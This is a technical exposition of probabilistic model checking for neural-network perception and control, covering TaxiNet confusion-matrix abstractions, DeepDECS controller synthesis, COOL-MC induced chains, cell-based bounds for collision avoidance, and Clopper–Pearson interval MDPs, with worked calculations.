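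The assumption that retries are independent is a bigger concern. If low sun causes one image to fail the check, the next nine will probably fail too. In the extreme case, where every retry after a failed check also fails, the system would abort in 17.9% of first steps instead of one in 30 million. The model also keeps the aircraft still during retries, whereas a real one keeps rolling. Neither query counts an abort as a failure, so a guard that rejected every image would have a failure probability of zero. Any comparison of guards should therefore report the probability of an abort alongside the failure probability.

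In a follow-up study, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) used a stricter guard. They assumed that the network's estimates could be arbitrarily wrong, computed which sequences of estimates could never lead the taxiing aircraft to a failure, and built a monitor that allows only those sequences. PRISM confirmed that the monitored model never fails. They then added the perception abstraction to find out how often the monitor would have to step in. For both a less accurate and a more accurate version of the network, the probability that it would step in approached 1 as the run grew longer.

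### When a misclassification matters

Researchers had derived Markov chains from confusion matrices before the TaxiNet study. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) modelled a car on a road of 65 cells, with a stretch of pavement beside cell 57. The car must stop in cell 56 if a pedestrian is on the pavement, and must not stop in that cell otherwise. At each step a classifier labels the pavement as having a pedestrian, another object or nothing, and the controller acts as if the label were correct. The car can change its speed by at most one cell per step.

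The algorithm first holds constant what is actually on the pavement. For every state of the car and every possible label, it finds the state the controller would take the car to and adds the label's probability to that transition. If two labels lead to the same next state, their probabilities add up, so confusing them does not affect the model at that point. Storm then computes the probability that the car meets its requirements.

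In their example, the classifier labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as another object with probability 2/15 and as nothing with probability 3/15. A car that starts at ten cells per step can stop in cell 56 only if it slows down at every one of ten steps. For the first nine, the label "object" is as good as "pedestrian", because either makes the car slow down. At the tenth, only "pedestrian" brings it to a halt. The probability of stopping correctly is

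(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09.

The paper prints 0.895, with the decimal point in the wrong place. The same misclassification is harmless nine times and decisive the tenth.

The calculation also assumes that the classifier's errors are independent from one step to the next. If each pedestrian instead kept the same label throughout, the car would stop correctly with probability 10/15, or about 0.67. Assuming independence makes the car look far too dangerous, because stopping requires ten acceptable labels in a row, whereas the same assumption made Pai's warning system look too safe.

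Badithela and colleagues also varied the classifier's recall, the share of real pedestrians that it finds, and its precision, the share of its pedestrian reports that are correct. Developers of safety-critical systems usually favour recall, at some cost to precision. Favouring recall made the car more likely to stop for pedestrians but also more likely to stop for no reason, which breaks another of its requirements. Maximising either measure could not satisfy all the requirements. Păsăreanu and colleagues extended this approach with confidence intervals and checks on the network itself.

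### Designing a controller around the errors

TaxiNet's guard discards every image that fails the check, including those the network would have classified correctly. In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) kept the images that fail and designed controllers that respond to them differently from images that pass. Their method, DeepDECS, starts with a Markov chain of the system under perfect perception, adds the network's measured errors, and searches for controllers that meet the requirements despite those errors.

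The method can use any check on the network that is fast enough to run during operation. Calinescu and colleagues used two. The confidence check requires the network to give its chosen class a probability of at least 0.8, after calibration to bring these probabilities closer to how often the network is correct. The robustness check requires the classification to stay the same for every input within a small distance of the original.

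One application is a mobile robot that carries goods between waypoints and may meet another moving agent. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to wait. The 49,000 simulated test cases were split by the result of the confidence check.

| True situation | Check | Predicted collision | Predicted clear | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
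| Collision course | Passed | 2,302 | 180 | 93% |
| Collision course | Failed | 2,786 | 353 | 89% |
| Clear | Passed | 1,266 | 25,095 | 95% |
| Clear | Failed | 8,447 | 8,571 | 50% |

When the path is clear and the check fails, the network is right no more than half the time. A controller with access to the check's result can rely on the network when the check passes and be more cautious when it fails.

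The check's result is random in the Markov chain, so each probability must be for a check result and a prediction occurring together. When the path is clear, the probability that the check passes and the prediction is correct is 25,095 divided by all 43,379 clear cases, or 0.58. The paper's general formula divides this way, but its worked example divides by only the clear cases with the same check result, which gives 0.95. An analyst who copied the example's figures into the model would get rows that add up to 2 instead of 1.

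The requirement is P≥0.9 [ ¬collision U done ], meaning that the robot completes its move without a collision with probability at least 0.9. The model puts another agent nearby with probability 0.8 and, if one is there, a collision course with probability 0.25. A robot that never waited would therefore collide 20% of the time. Now suppose it waits whenever the network predicts a collision, then looks again. Without the check, the network misses 9.5% of collision courses and raises a false alarm in 22.4% of clear cases. If x is the probability of a collision, the reachability equation is

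x = 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.095 + 0.8 × (0.25 × 0.905 + 0.75 × 0.224) × x.

The first term represents a missed collision course, and the second represents a wait followed by a new attempt. The solution is about 0.028, so this simple controller already meets the requirement. Its weakness is that it spends time waiting for agents that would not have hit it.

DeepDECS therefore looks for the best compromises between safety and journey time. With one check, the controller has four settings, each the probability of waiting after one combination of prediction and check result. Varying each in steps of 0.1 gives 14,641 controllers, which PRISM analyses. The method then discards those that fall below 0.9 and keeps those that no other controller beats on both safety and time. Each search for the robot, with or without checks, took less than an hour on a laptop. Controllers that used either check came much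 closer to the results of perfect perception than those that used none, and the robustness check did slightly better than the confidence check. The researchers also designed controllers assuming that the network was always right. Only two of these appeared to meet the requirement, and their real performance in the model differed from the forecast.

The other application concerns cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. A network uses eye movements, heart rate and data from the car to classify the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. The controller then chooses among the eight combinations of visual, acoustic and haptic alerts. The training and test data came from a driving simulator study. Over a 45-minute trip, the expected total risk had to stay below 100 and the expected nuisance to the driver below 6,000, on scales the researchers defined.

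There were too many possible controllers to try them all, so a genetic algorithm evaluated up to 200,000 candidates, which took five hours on five processors. No controller designed on the assumption of a perfect network met both limits. In this application the confidence check helped much more than the robustness check, and using both was only slightly better than using the confidence check alone. Running both checks took 110 milliseconds per prediction, far less than the 30 seconds that a United Nations regulation allows for establishing that a driver is unavailable.

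Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse, since the controller can ignore the result. The theorem assumes the probabilities are exact, but they are estimated from test data. Each added check doubles the number of groups into which that data must be split, so twice as many estimates must come from the same images. Both applications, one with a robot and one with a car, are simulations.

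### Size and assumptions

The main advantage of a perception abstraction is that its size depends on the number of classes or bins and not on the network. TaxiNet's two matrices would have 34 entries regardless of the network's size. The analyst also needs no mathematical description of the camera or the weather. However, finer bins make the model larger and leave fewer test images for each matrix entry. In Păsăreanu and colleagues' follow-up study, the model of the controller and aircraft grew from 99 states with three position bins to 92,709 with 101.

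The TaxiNet study assumes that the distribution of images the network receives stays fixed over time, and that the test images are independent samples from that distribution for each state of the aircraft. The independence is doubtful because, as the follow-up study notes, images for systems like this one are typically taken in sequence from simulations. If the 11,108 test images were collected this way, they contain less information than the same number of independent images would.

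The controller can also make the test set unrepresentative. For example, it might tend to leave the aircraft about 1.5 metres from the line, near the edge of the central bin, where small errors are enough to put the estimate in the wrong bin. The network would then misclassify the position more often than it did on test images spread evenly across the bin. The table has only one row for the whole bin, so it would not reflect the difference.

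The guarantees hold only for the conditions that the test data represent. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of an outdoor vision system that is trained in summer but has to operate in snow. A later extension of their work, *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025), designs a new controller during operation when conditions change. Lighting alone can change a network's error rates. TaxiNet's confusion matrices in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) differ greatly between bright and dark images.

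## Modelling a learned controller or policy

Many learned controllers take simple inputs, such as position, speed and remaining fuel, so they need no perception abstraction. If the model has few enough states, an analyst can run the network in each one and compute the controller's failure probability in the model. If the states are continuous, the analyst can only compute an upper bound on that probability.

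### Building the induced chain

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, introduced a tool that connects neural policies to Storm. It needs an MDP of the environment, written in PRISM's language, a trained policy and a PCTL property. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, sets out the algorithm:

1. Begin at the initial state.
2. If the chain already contains the state, or the state has no bearing on the property, go no further from it.
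3. Otherwise, add the state and its labels to the chain.
4. Convert the state into the inputs that the network expects, and run the network to obtain an action a.
5. For every next state s′ with P(s, a, s′) above zero, copy that probability into the chain and repeat from step 2 with s′.
6. When no states remain to explore, pass the chain to Storm, which computes the probability.

In the earlier example with actions A and B, suppose the network selects B at the start. The algorithm copies B's three probabilities, then explores the degraded state. It never reads A's row, and Storm returns 0.014.

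The network can be any size, because the algorithm only runs it once in each reachable state. The chain also leaves out states that the policy never reaches, although this doesn't always remove many. In Gross's model of sepsis treatment, the trained policy could still reach all 717 states, and only the number of transitions fell, from 112,821 to 35,045.

The method requires discrete states and actions, and the action must depend only on the current state. If a policy has memory, the modeller has to add the memory's contents to the state, which multiplies the number of states. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) extended the method to policies that choose actions at random.

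For such a policy, each transition probability is an average over the actions, weighted by how often the policy picks each one. The figure of 0.0158 for a network that picks A in 30% of starts came from the same kind of average.

The policy can be a language model. The tool in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes each state in a prompt and extracts the action from the language model's answer. At the time, language models did worse on these tasks than ordinary reinforcement learning. A language model may also answer the same prompt differently each time. If it would pick A in 30% of starts, a chain built from one answer per state would incorrectly give a failure probability of either 0.020 or 0.014.

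### Policies that language models write

A language model can instead write a small network, which then stays fixed. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had two language models write every weight of such networks as numbers, without any training. This is possible because a few artificial neurons can express a rule exactly. A common type of neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, a function written relu. For a whole number of fuel units,

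relu(fuel − 3) − relu(fuel − 4)

is 1 if the fuel is at least 4 and 0 if it is less. Further neurons can combine several such conditions into a rule for choosing an action.

The language model received the PRISM model, the property and a short description of the task. After writing a network, it could correct the weights using a list of states where the network's action was not optimal. COOL-MC then built the induced chain, and Storm computed the probability of meeting the requirement. If the probability was too low, the language model received the result and tried again.

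The three tasks were crossing a slippery grid, running a taxi and trading in a simplified stock market. In all 18 runs, the first network already achieved the best possible probability, which was 0.822 on the slippery grid and 1 in the other two tasks. Gross then added a safety rule for the taxi, which must never carry a passenger with fewer than four units of fuel before it has completed two jobs:

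P≥1 [ ¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2 ]

All six runs produced a network that obeys this rule, but one of them took an odd route.

| Version of the network | States with an optimal action | Probability of meeting the rule |
|---|---|---|
| As first written | 37.9% | 1 |
| After corrections from the list of states | 98.4% | 0 |

The first network chose wrong actions in most states, but it never reached the states where this mattered. The corrected network chose wrong actions in fewer than 2% of states, yet it broke the rule in every run. A single wrong action can cause this if every run passes through the state where it occurs. An engineer comparing the two networks by accuracy alone would have chosen the corrected one, even though it was less safe. One round of feedback from Storm then repaired it.

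Gross also tested the six networks written for two taxi jobs on a third job. Four completed it with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The earlier check could not have shown this because the two-job model ends before it reaches the states where those two networks fail.

These are small problems, with at most 16,496 states and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Even at this size, 40 of the language models' 95 answers had the wrong network shape, usually because a matrix had a row too many or too few. The language models also worked from the same PRISM model that Storm checked. If that model had been wrong about the fuel consumption, the network would have been wrong too, and the verification would not have caught the error.

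### Dividing continuous states into cells

When the state space is continuous, the analyst divides it into cells and finds every action the network might take in each cell. The cells become the states of an MDP, and the actions become its choices. The model checker then picks the worst choice in every cell, which gives an upper bound on the failure probability from any point in that cell.

Suppose the starting state in the A/B example is now a cell in which a position x ranges from 0 to 2. The network scores action B as x and action A as x − 1.5, and picks the action with the higher score. It therefore always picks B, and its true failure probability is 0.014. A simple analysis computes a range for each score over the whole cell, rather than comparing the scores at each point, and rules out an action only if the ranges don't overlap.

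| Part of the cell | Range of A's score | Range of B's score | Actions not ruled out | Bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | −1.5 to 0.5 | 0 to 2 | A and B | 0.020 |
| 0 to 1 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0 to 1 | B | 0.014 |
| 1 to 2 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 1 to 2 | B | 0.014 |

Over the whole cell, A's highest score of 0.5 exceeds B's lowest score of 0. The analysis therefore cannot rule out A, and the safe bound is 0.020, even though the network never picks A. Splitting the cell once rules out A and lowers the bound to 0.014. If the network did pick A somewhere in the cell, 0.020 would be the true value there, and no amount of splitting would bring the bound below it.

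The bound can also be loose when the action is certain, because different points in a cell can lead to different cells. Suppose B's 2% chance of degradation could take the system into either of two cells, depending on the starting point, with failure probabilities of 0.20 and 0.40. The safe calculation uses the higher probability for every point and gives 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.018. Splitting the starting cell helps here too, because each smaller piece leads to a smaller region.

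### A controller whose commands sometimes go wrong

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) applies this approach to controllers with faulty hardware. Its algorithm, MOSAIC, combines a neural policy with a deterministic model of the environment and a fault model, which gives the probability of each possible outcome when the controller issues a command. In the paper's experiments, every command had a 20% chance of taking effect twice.

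This is easy to calculate from a single starting point, because seven commands, each of which either repeats or doesn't, allow at most 128 different runs. But there are infinitely many starting points, so MOSAIC works with boxes, each defined by a range for every variable. To find where the network picks a given action, MOSAIC adds a final layer whose output is negative where the network picks that action and positive elsewhere. It then bounds the output over a box. If the bounds show that the output is negative throughout, the network always picks the action there, and if positive throughout, it never does. Otherwise, MOSAIC halves the box along its longest side and checks each half. PRISM computes the largest failure probability in the resulting MDP, and Bacci and Parker prove that no starting point in a box can have a higher one.

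The tests covered two standard control problems, keeping a pendulum upright and balancing a pole on a moving cart, using networks with three layers of 64 neurons. The pendulum's MDP had up to about 160,000 states, or 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting, and took roughly 50 minutes. The cart's had up to about 75,000 states and took 30 minutes. For part of the pendulum's starting region, the upper bound on failure probability was zero, so no combination of repeated commands could make it fail in the time allowed. This guarantee is meaningful because at least one command repeats in 79% of seven-step runs. However, the longest reported horizon was seven steps, while training episodes lasted up to 1,000.

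### Aircraft collision avoidance

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) reached a horizon of 40 steps. It analysed networks that advise a pilot to climb, descend or do nothing when another aircraft approaches. The networks are loosely based on ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that uses a very large lookup table. Earlier work had found that a network could replace such a table using a thousandth of the storage. There is one network for each possible previous advisory, and each network chooses among nine advisories. Each has five hidden layers of 25 neurons, and its inputs are the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft and the time until they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. The failure is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally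 and within 100 feet vertically.

The environment model advances one second at a time. The other aircraft accelerates upwards, downwards or not at all, with equal probability. The pilot responds to the previous advisory instead of the current one, which represents a short delay, and accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time. For a cell c, the bound on the failure probability is

x(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ pᵢ · max over c′ in Cᵢ of x(c′)

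Here A(c) is the set of advisories that a network verification tool could not rule out, pᵢ is the probability of the i-th combination of accelerations, and Cᵢ is the set of cells that this combination could lead to from somewhere in c. The first maximum accounts for uncertainty about which advisory the network chooses, and the second accounts for uncertainty about which cell the aircraft reach.

The researchers split cells in two stages. Before the probability calculation, they split any cell with more than one possible advisory, so that small cells were concentrated where the network's advice changes. They first ran the network at the corners of each cell, and if the corners gave different advisories, they could split the cell without calling the slower verification tool. This took about 11 minutes for the full problem, compared with an estimated four and a half hours for uniformly small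 cells. During the calculation, they split further wherever the possible next cells had very different failure probabilities.

They first tried a simplified problem in which the other aircraft descends at a constant 90 feet per second. The table gives the highest bound for any encounter that begins 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

| Splitting during the calculation | Cells | Time | Bound |
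|---|---|---|---|
| None | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Where next cells differ by more than 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| Where next cells differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| Where next cells differ by more than 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| The same, and where possible advisories differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

An upper bound of 1.0 on the failure probability is useless because it is correct for any system. Nearly all of the improvement came from narrowing down where the aircraft would go. Also narrowing down the network's choice during the calculation quadrupled the running time for a small further gain, probably because the first stage had already removed most of the uncertainty about that choice.

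The highest bound for the full problem was 0.0605, which took about ten days to compute on nine processor cores. It occurs when both aircraft are descending fast and the other aircraft is about 660 feet below. For two aircraft in level flight, the bound was 0.0473. The researchers also simulated 1,000 encounters from each of several starting points and found a similar pattern with somewhat lower probabilities, so the bounds are not extremely loose. Early on, the method also exposed an error in how they had generated the networks, which they might otherwise have missed.

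The 6% chance of a near collision is an upper limit for the worst encounter, with a pilot who often does the opposite of what the system advises. It is also a probability per encounter, so to compare it with a target per flight hour, an engineer would need to know how often such encounters occur and how often they begin in the dangerous states.

### Refining an abstraction until it gives an answer

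Some models have too many discrete states to list. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2025) handles these by grouping states according to conditions such as x + y ≤ 1. All states that satisfy the same conditions become one abstract state. The method starts with a single condition, which separates unsafe states from the rest, and adds more only when needed.

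The user sets a threshold for the failure probability. The algorithm computes the highest failure probability in the abstract model, and if this is within the threshold, the policy is safe. Otherwise, the algorithm checks whether real runs correspond to the abstract runs that lead to failure. If enough do, the policy is unsafe. If not, the grouping was too coarse, and the algorithm adds a condition that separates the states it had wrongly merged.

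The grouping can mislead in several ways. An abstract run may be impossible in the environment, or it may require actions the network never chooses. Two runs may also each be possible, but only from different starting states. Suppose the threshold is 0.10 and two abstract runs each lead to failure with probability 0.06. Their combined probability, 0.12, exceeds the threshold. But if each run is possible only from a different real starting state, no real start has a failure probability above 0.06, and the algorithm has to separate the two starts.

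The method can also produce lower and upper bounds by moving the threshold in small steps. Vinzent and colleagues tried it on 32 combinations of policy and task, which involved stacking blocks, sliding puzzle tiles and loading a truck. The networks had two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons. The method finished on 16 of the combinations within limits of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. It took about two hours to establish that one policy for stacking four blocks fails with a probability between 0.17 and 0.19.

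That policy was the safest of the 16. Ten of the others fail with probability 0.95 or more, so most of the completed analyses proved that a policy is unsafe. In ten of the 16 unfinished cases, the analysis showed only that the failure probability lies between 0.1 and 1. None of the results comes near the failure probabilities that safety standards require, but the method is still a clear advance on writing the network into a standard model checker's input language. Vinzent and colleagues tried that with five tools. Storm solved one case, and the other four solved none.

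*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes much the same position. The most mature tools check a single decision, for example whether a robot might drive forward with an obstacle directly ahead. This isn't enough to estimate a failure probability, because a policy can pass such a check at every step and still fail as small errors build up. For methods that cover many steps, the survey finds no standard benchmarks and identifies scalability as the main bottleneck. The open problems it lists include rare failures over long periods, inaccurate environment models and policies with memory. It also lists transformers, the type of network behind language models, because they break the mathematical assumptions that many existing tools depend on.

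### Fitting a chain to execution records

When a policy is too complex to analyse and nobody has a model of its environment, an analyst can record the system in operation and fit a Markov chain to the records. Dong, Zhao and Huang did this in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems* for a small wheeled robot that a neural network steers around obstacles. They reduced the robot's situation to five levels of risk. The lowest applies when the nearest obstacle is more than three metres away, the next three cover shorter distances, and the last is a crash. They call the resulting Markov chain a failure-process chain.

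To estimate the probability of moving from one level to another, Dong and colleagues counted how often the robot did so and divided by the number of transitions out of the first level. A second chain, with two states, models the end of the mission, which has the same probability at every step. PRISM then computed several properties of the combined chain. Safety is the probability that the robot finishes without a crash, and robustness is the probability that it does so after reaching the most dangerous level short of a crash. They found that ordinary training did not improve these properties, and that some of them conflicted.

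The chain's accuracy is limited by its five states, which do not distinguish a robot that is 1.5 metres from a wall and approaching it from one that is 1.5 metres away and leaving. If the records contain equal numbers of each, the chain gives both an even chance of getting closer, which is wrong for both.

Ending the mission at random also changes the estimated failure probability. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of crashing at each step. If every mission lasts 100 steps, the robot would crash in 63% of missions. If the mission instead has a 1% chance of ending at each step, the average length is still 100 steps, but the model gives a crash probability of only about 50%. The two results nearly agree when crashes are rare.

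Dong and colleagues used 300 recorded runs because adding more changed the results little, and they did not calculate confidence intervals. Stable results are weak evidence about rare events. By the 3/p rule, even 300 independent runs without a crash would support only the claim that fewer than 1% of runs crash.

Researchers have recently applied the same idea to language-model agents, which plan, use software tools, read the results and repeat. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes ProbGuard, which learns a Markov chain from an agent's past runs and uses it to issue warnings, with statistical bounds on the probabilities. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, which focuses more on testing whether a Markov chain is a suitable model.

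TraceToChain describes each step of a run by features such as the type of tool and whether an error occurred. It groups similar steps automatically, and the groups become states with names like "plan", "tool call" and "retry". Every run ends in one of two final states, success or failure. If the agent moved from group i to group j in cᵢⱼ of its cᵢ recorded steps from i, and there are m groups, the estimated probability is

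(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (cᵢ + m + 2).

The TaxiNet model gave unseen events zero probability. Adding 1 to every count avoids this, but it also sets a minimum for every probability. With six groups, an agent that never failed in 100 visits to a state would still have an estimated failure probability of 1/108, or 0.9%, per visit. This estimate is cautious, but it comes from the formula and not from any observed failure.

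The chain must then pass two tests. The first compares the time successful runs take in the records with the time the chain predicts. The second checks whether the next step depends only on the current step or also on the one before it. The second test is essential because a chain can correctly predict how long success takes while misrepresenting how the agent achieves it. On 15 sets of artificial runs in which the previous step did matter, the timing test accepted every chain and the second test rejected every one.

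On seven further sets of artificial runs, the researchers fitted a chain to half of the data and used it to predict the other half. The predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was never off by more than 5.3 percentage points. This may be accurate enough to compare two agents that fail a quarter of the time, but not to tell whether an agent fails once in 10,000 runs. The researchers have not yet tested the method on raw records from real agent benchmarks.

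A fitted chain also describes one policy in one environment, and its probabilities combine the effects of both. An engineer who retrains the network therefore needs new records to fit a new chain, whereas COOL-MC can rebuild the induced chain from the same environment model.

### When the environment model is itself learned

COOL-MC, MOSAIC and the method of Katz and colleagues all take the environment's behaviour as given. In practice, engineers often estimate it from data, and even a perfect check of the policy does not correct a mistake in that estimate.

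In the A/B example, A looks safer whenever the estimated probability of failure from the degraded state is below 0.125. If a learned model has an estimate of 0.10 instead of the true 0.20, a policy trained in that model to avoid failure would pick A. Model checking would then give a failure probability of 0.010 for this policy and show that no other policy does better in the learned model, although the true probability is 0.020. Training made the problem worse here because it led the policy to the action whose risk the model underestimated most.

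Small errors in the learned model can also add up. Suppose that in every state, the model assigns at most a fraction ε of the probability to the wrong next states. The computed probability of failure within k steps can then be wrong by as much as 1 − (1 − ε)^k. If ε is 0.001, this is about 0.095 for 100 steps. The actual error is usually much smaller, but a computed probability of one in a million means little without evidence that the error is much smaller than this bound.

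One response is to learn a model that represents its own uncertainty. *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2024) uses networks whose weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values, so they predict a distribution over next states. The method divides the states into cells and works backwards from a goal to find a lower bound on the probability of reaching it without entering an unsafe region. In one navigation task, this bound was eight to nine times higher for policies designed to maximise it than for policies from ordinary reinforcement learning.

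These guarantees also hold only for the learned model. Wicker and colleagues note that their results are valid for a specific distribution of the weights, which depends on the approximation used to compute it. A different approximation could change the bound even if the policy and the real environment stayed the same.

Their calculation also draws new weights at every step, which treats uncertainty about the environment as independent from one step to the next. Suppose the data leave a 1% chance that a vehicle's brakes are too weak, and that a crash requires three inadequate stops in a row. With a new draw for each stop, the probability of a crash over three stops is 0.01³, or one in a million. But weak brakes would make all three stops inadequate, so the probability of a crash is actually the 1% chance that the brakes are weak.

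## Bounding the error from limited data

A failure probability from a model checker can be no more accurate than the estimates in the model allow, even if the checker reports it to ten decimal places. TaxiNet's probability of a heading failure within two control steps, 0.0098, depends heavily on one count. Of the 1,972 test images in which the aircraft pointed right, the network classified 211 as pointing left. Another 1,972 images from the same conditions could easily give a count of 195 or 225, and the model checker would then compute a different failure probability with the same apparent precision. To allow for this, an analyst can replace each estimate with a range and compute the highest failure probability that the ranges permit.

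### An interval for each estimate

If the images are independent, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads when someone repeatedly tosses a biased coin. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the error rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. Suppose the network made k errors on n images. The upper end of the 95% interval is the error rate p at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of only 2.5%:

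Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summed over i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of n. The lower end is the rate at which k or more errors would have a probability of 2.5%.

For 211 errors in 1,972 images, the interval runs from 0.0937 to 0.1215. If every other probability stays the same, the two-step failure probability could range from 0.0086 to 0.0111.

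The 95% confidence level means that if many teams each collected their own test images and computed an interval using the same method, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true error rate. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval because, unlike some simpler methods, it never falls short of its stated confidence level.

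Hoeffding's inequality, a common alternative, is also safe but gives wider intervals, because their width doesn't depend on how rare the errors are. For the same 211 errors, it gives 0.076 to 0.138. The difference is much greater when errors are rare. If the network makes no errors on 2,101 images, the upper limit is 0.030 with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.0018 with Clopper–Pearson. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson throughout for this reason. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) proves that a more recent method, based on sampling scenarios, is a weaker version of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) adopted Clopper–Pearson after that result.

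### The worst case over an interval MDP

An interval MDP has a range for each transition probability instead of a single number. To find the highest failure probability, the model checker changes the averaging rule to

x(s) = max over p of Σ p(s′) · x(s′)

where p can be any set of probabilities that lie within their ranges and add up to 1. If the model also has actions, the maximum covers those too, unless a controller chooses them. In that case the model checker can look for the policy with the lowest worst-case failure probability.

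To find the maximum, the program first gives every next state its lower limit. It then distributes the remaining probability among the next states, from the highest failure probability to the lowest, filling each one to its upper limit before moving on. The table applies this to a TaxiNet aircraft that is right of centre and points right, using 95% intervals.

| Estimated heading | Interval | Worst-case value |
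|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.0937 to 0.1215 | 0.1215 |
| Straight | 0.3558 to 0.3991 | 0.3851 |
| Right | 0.4934 to 0.5380 | 0.4934 |

An estimate of "left" is the most dangerous, so its probability is set to its upper limit. It causes a second wrong right turn if the network also places the aircraft in the centre or left of centre, which has a probability of about 0.34. An estimate of "straight" causes one only if the network places the aircraft left of centre, which has a probability of about 0.001. The probability of "straight" can't reach its upper limit, because the probability of "right" must be at least 0.4934 and the row must add up to 1.

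### Covering all the estimates together

The worst case is a valid bound only if every interval contains its true value. A 95% interval has up to a 5% chance of missing its true value. With 20 such intervals, the chance that at least one misses could be as high as 64% if the misses were independent.

The usual remedy is the union bound, which states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. To have 95% confidence in 20 intervals together, the analyst divides the allowed 5% chance of a miss by 20 and computes each interval at 99.75%. The chance that any interval misses its true value is then at most 5%, even if the misses are correlated. At 99.75%, the interval for 211 errors in 1,972 images runs from 0.087 to 0.130, about 50% wider than at 95%.

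The two-step TaxiNet calculation depends on 18 estimated probabilities if we merge the position bins that the controller treats alike. With a 99.75% interval for each, the failure probability lies between about 0.007 and 0.014, compared with the point estimate of 0.0098.

This result contains two probabilities, which *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) also keeps separate in its guarantees for camera-based systems. The 0.014 is a bound on how often the aircraft fails. The 5% is the risk that this bound is wrong because the test images were unrepresentative by chance. Raising the overall confidence from 95% to 99.9% would reduce that risk to 0.1% and widen the TaxiNet intervals by only about a third.

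A more detailed table needs a higher confidence level for each interval and splits the data into smaller counts. A joint table for position and heading would have 225 entries, so each TaxiNet interval would need a confidence level of about 99.98%. In the joint tables for bright images in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, several entries are counts between zero and four. When an error occurs only once in a large set of images, the upper end of the 95% interval for its probability is about 220 times the lower end. TaxiNet's separate tables avoid this, but their intervals don't account for possible correlation between position and heading errors.

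Interval bounds can also be too conservative. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, point out that an interval MDP treats every transition probability as a separate unknown, even when several depend on the same quantity. Suppose a failure requires one wrong reading followed by one correct reading, and the error rate p is between 0.4 and 0.6. The failure probability is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. An interval MDP allows an error rate of 0.6 for the first reading and 0.4 for the second, so its upper bound is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

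If two transitions have the same probability, the analyst can pool their counts, which gives one narrower interval and leaves fewer intervals for the union bound to cover. Schnitzer and colleagues extend this to probabilities that are related but not equal. In one example, a Mars rover receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels, and the chance of success at each location is a different mixture of the two channels' reliabilities. Their method finds the pairs of reliabilities that are consistent with all the intervals at once, which gives substantially tighter bounds from the same data. Computing the exact worst case is very hard in general, so they use approximations that can only err on the cautious side.

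### Errors that never occurred in testing

The network never classified a left heading as a right one in 2,101 test images. When the count is zero, the lower limit is also zero, so the analyst can put the whole 5% on the upper side. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is then about 0.0014, which agrees with the 3/p rule.

In the original model, the probability of two successive left turns, which also cause a heading failure, was only about 5 in a million. With an error rate of 0.0014 instead of zero, it is

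0.121 × (0.627 × 0.0014 + 0.001 × 0.044) ≈ 0.00011,

or 1.1 in 10,000, which is about 20 times higher. The total failure probability hardly changes, rising from 0.0098 to 0.0099, because wrong right turns cause nearly all the failures. But if engineers retrained the network and eliminated those, the left turns would be all that remained. The point estimates would then give a failure probability of 5 in a million, when 2,101 images can't support a claim below about 1 in 10,000.

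An analyst must know that a transition is possible to give it an interval. If a state has no data, the only safe interval for each possible transition is 0 to 1. Schnitzer and colleagues note that a lower limit of zero causes no difficulty for simple reachability questions. More complex properties can depend on which transitions exist, so methods for these often assume that the possible transitions are known and replace the lower limit of zero with a tiny positive number.

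### Writing the answer as a formula

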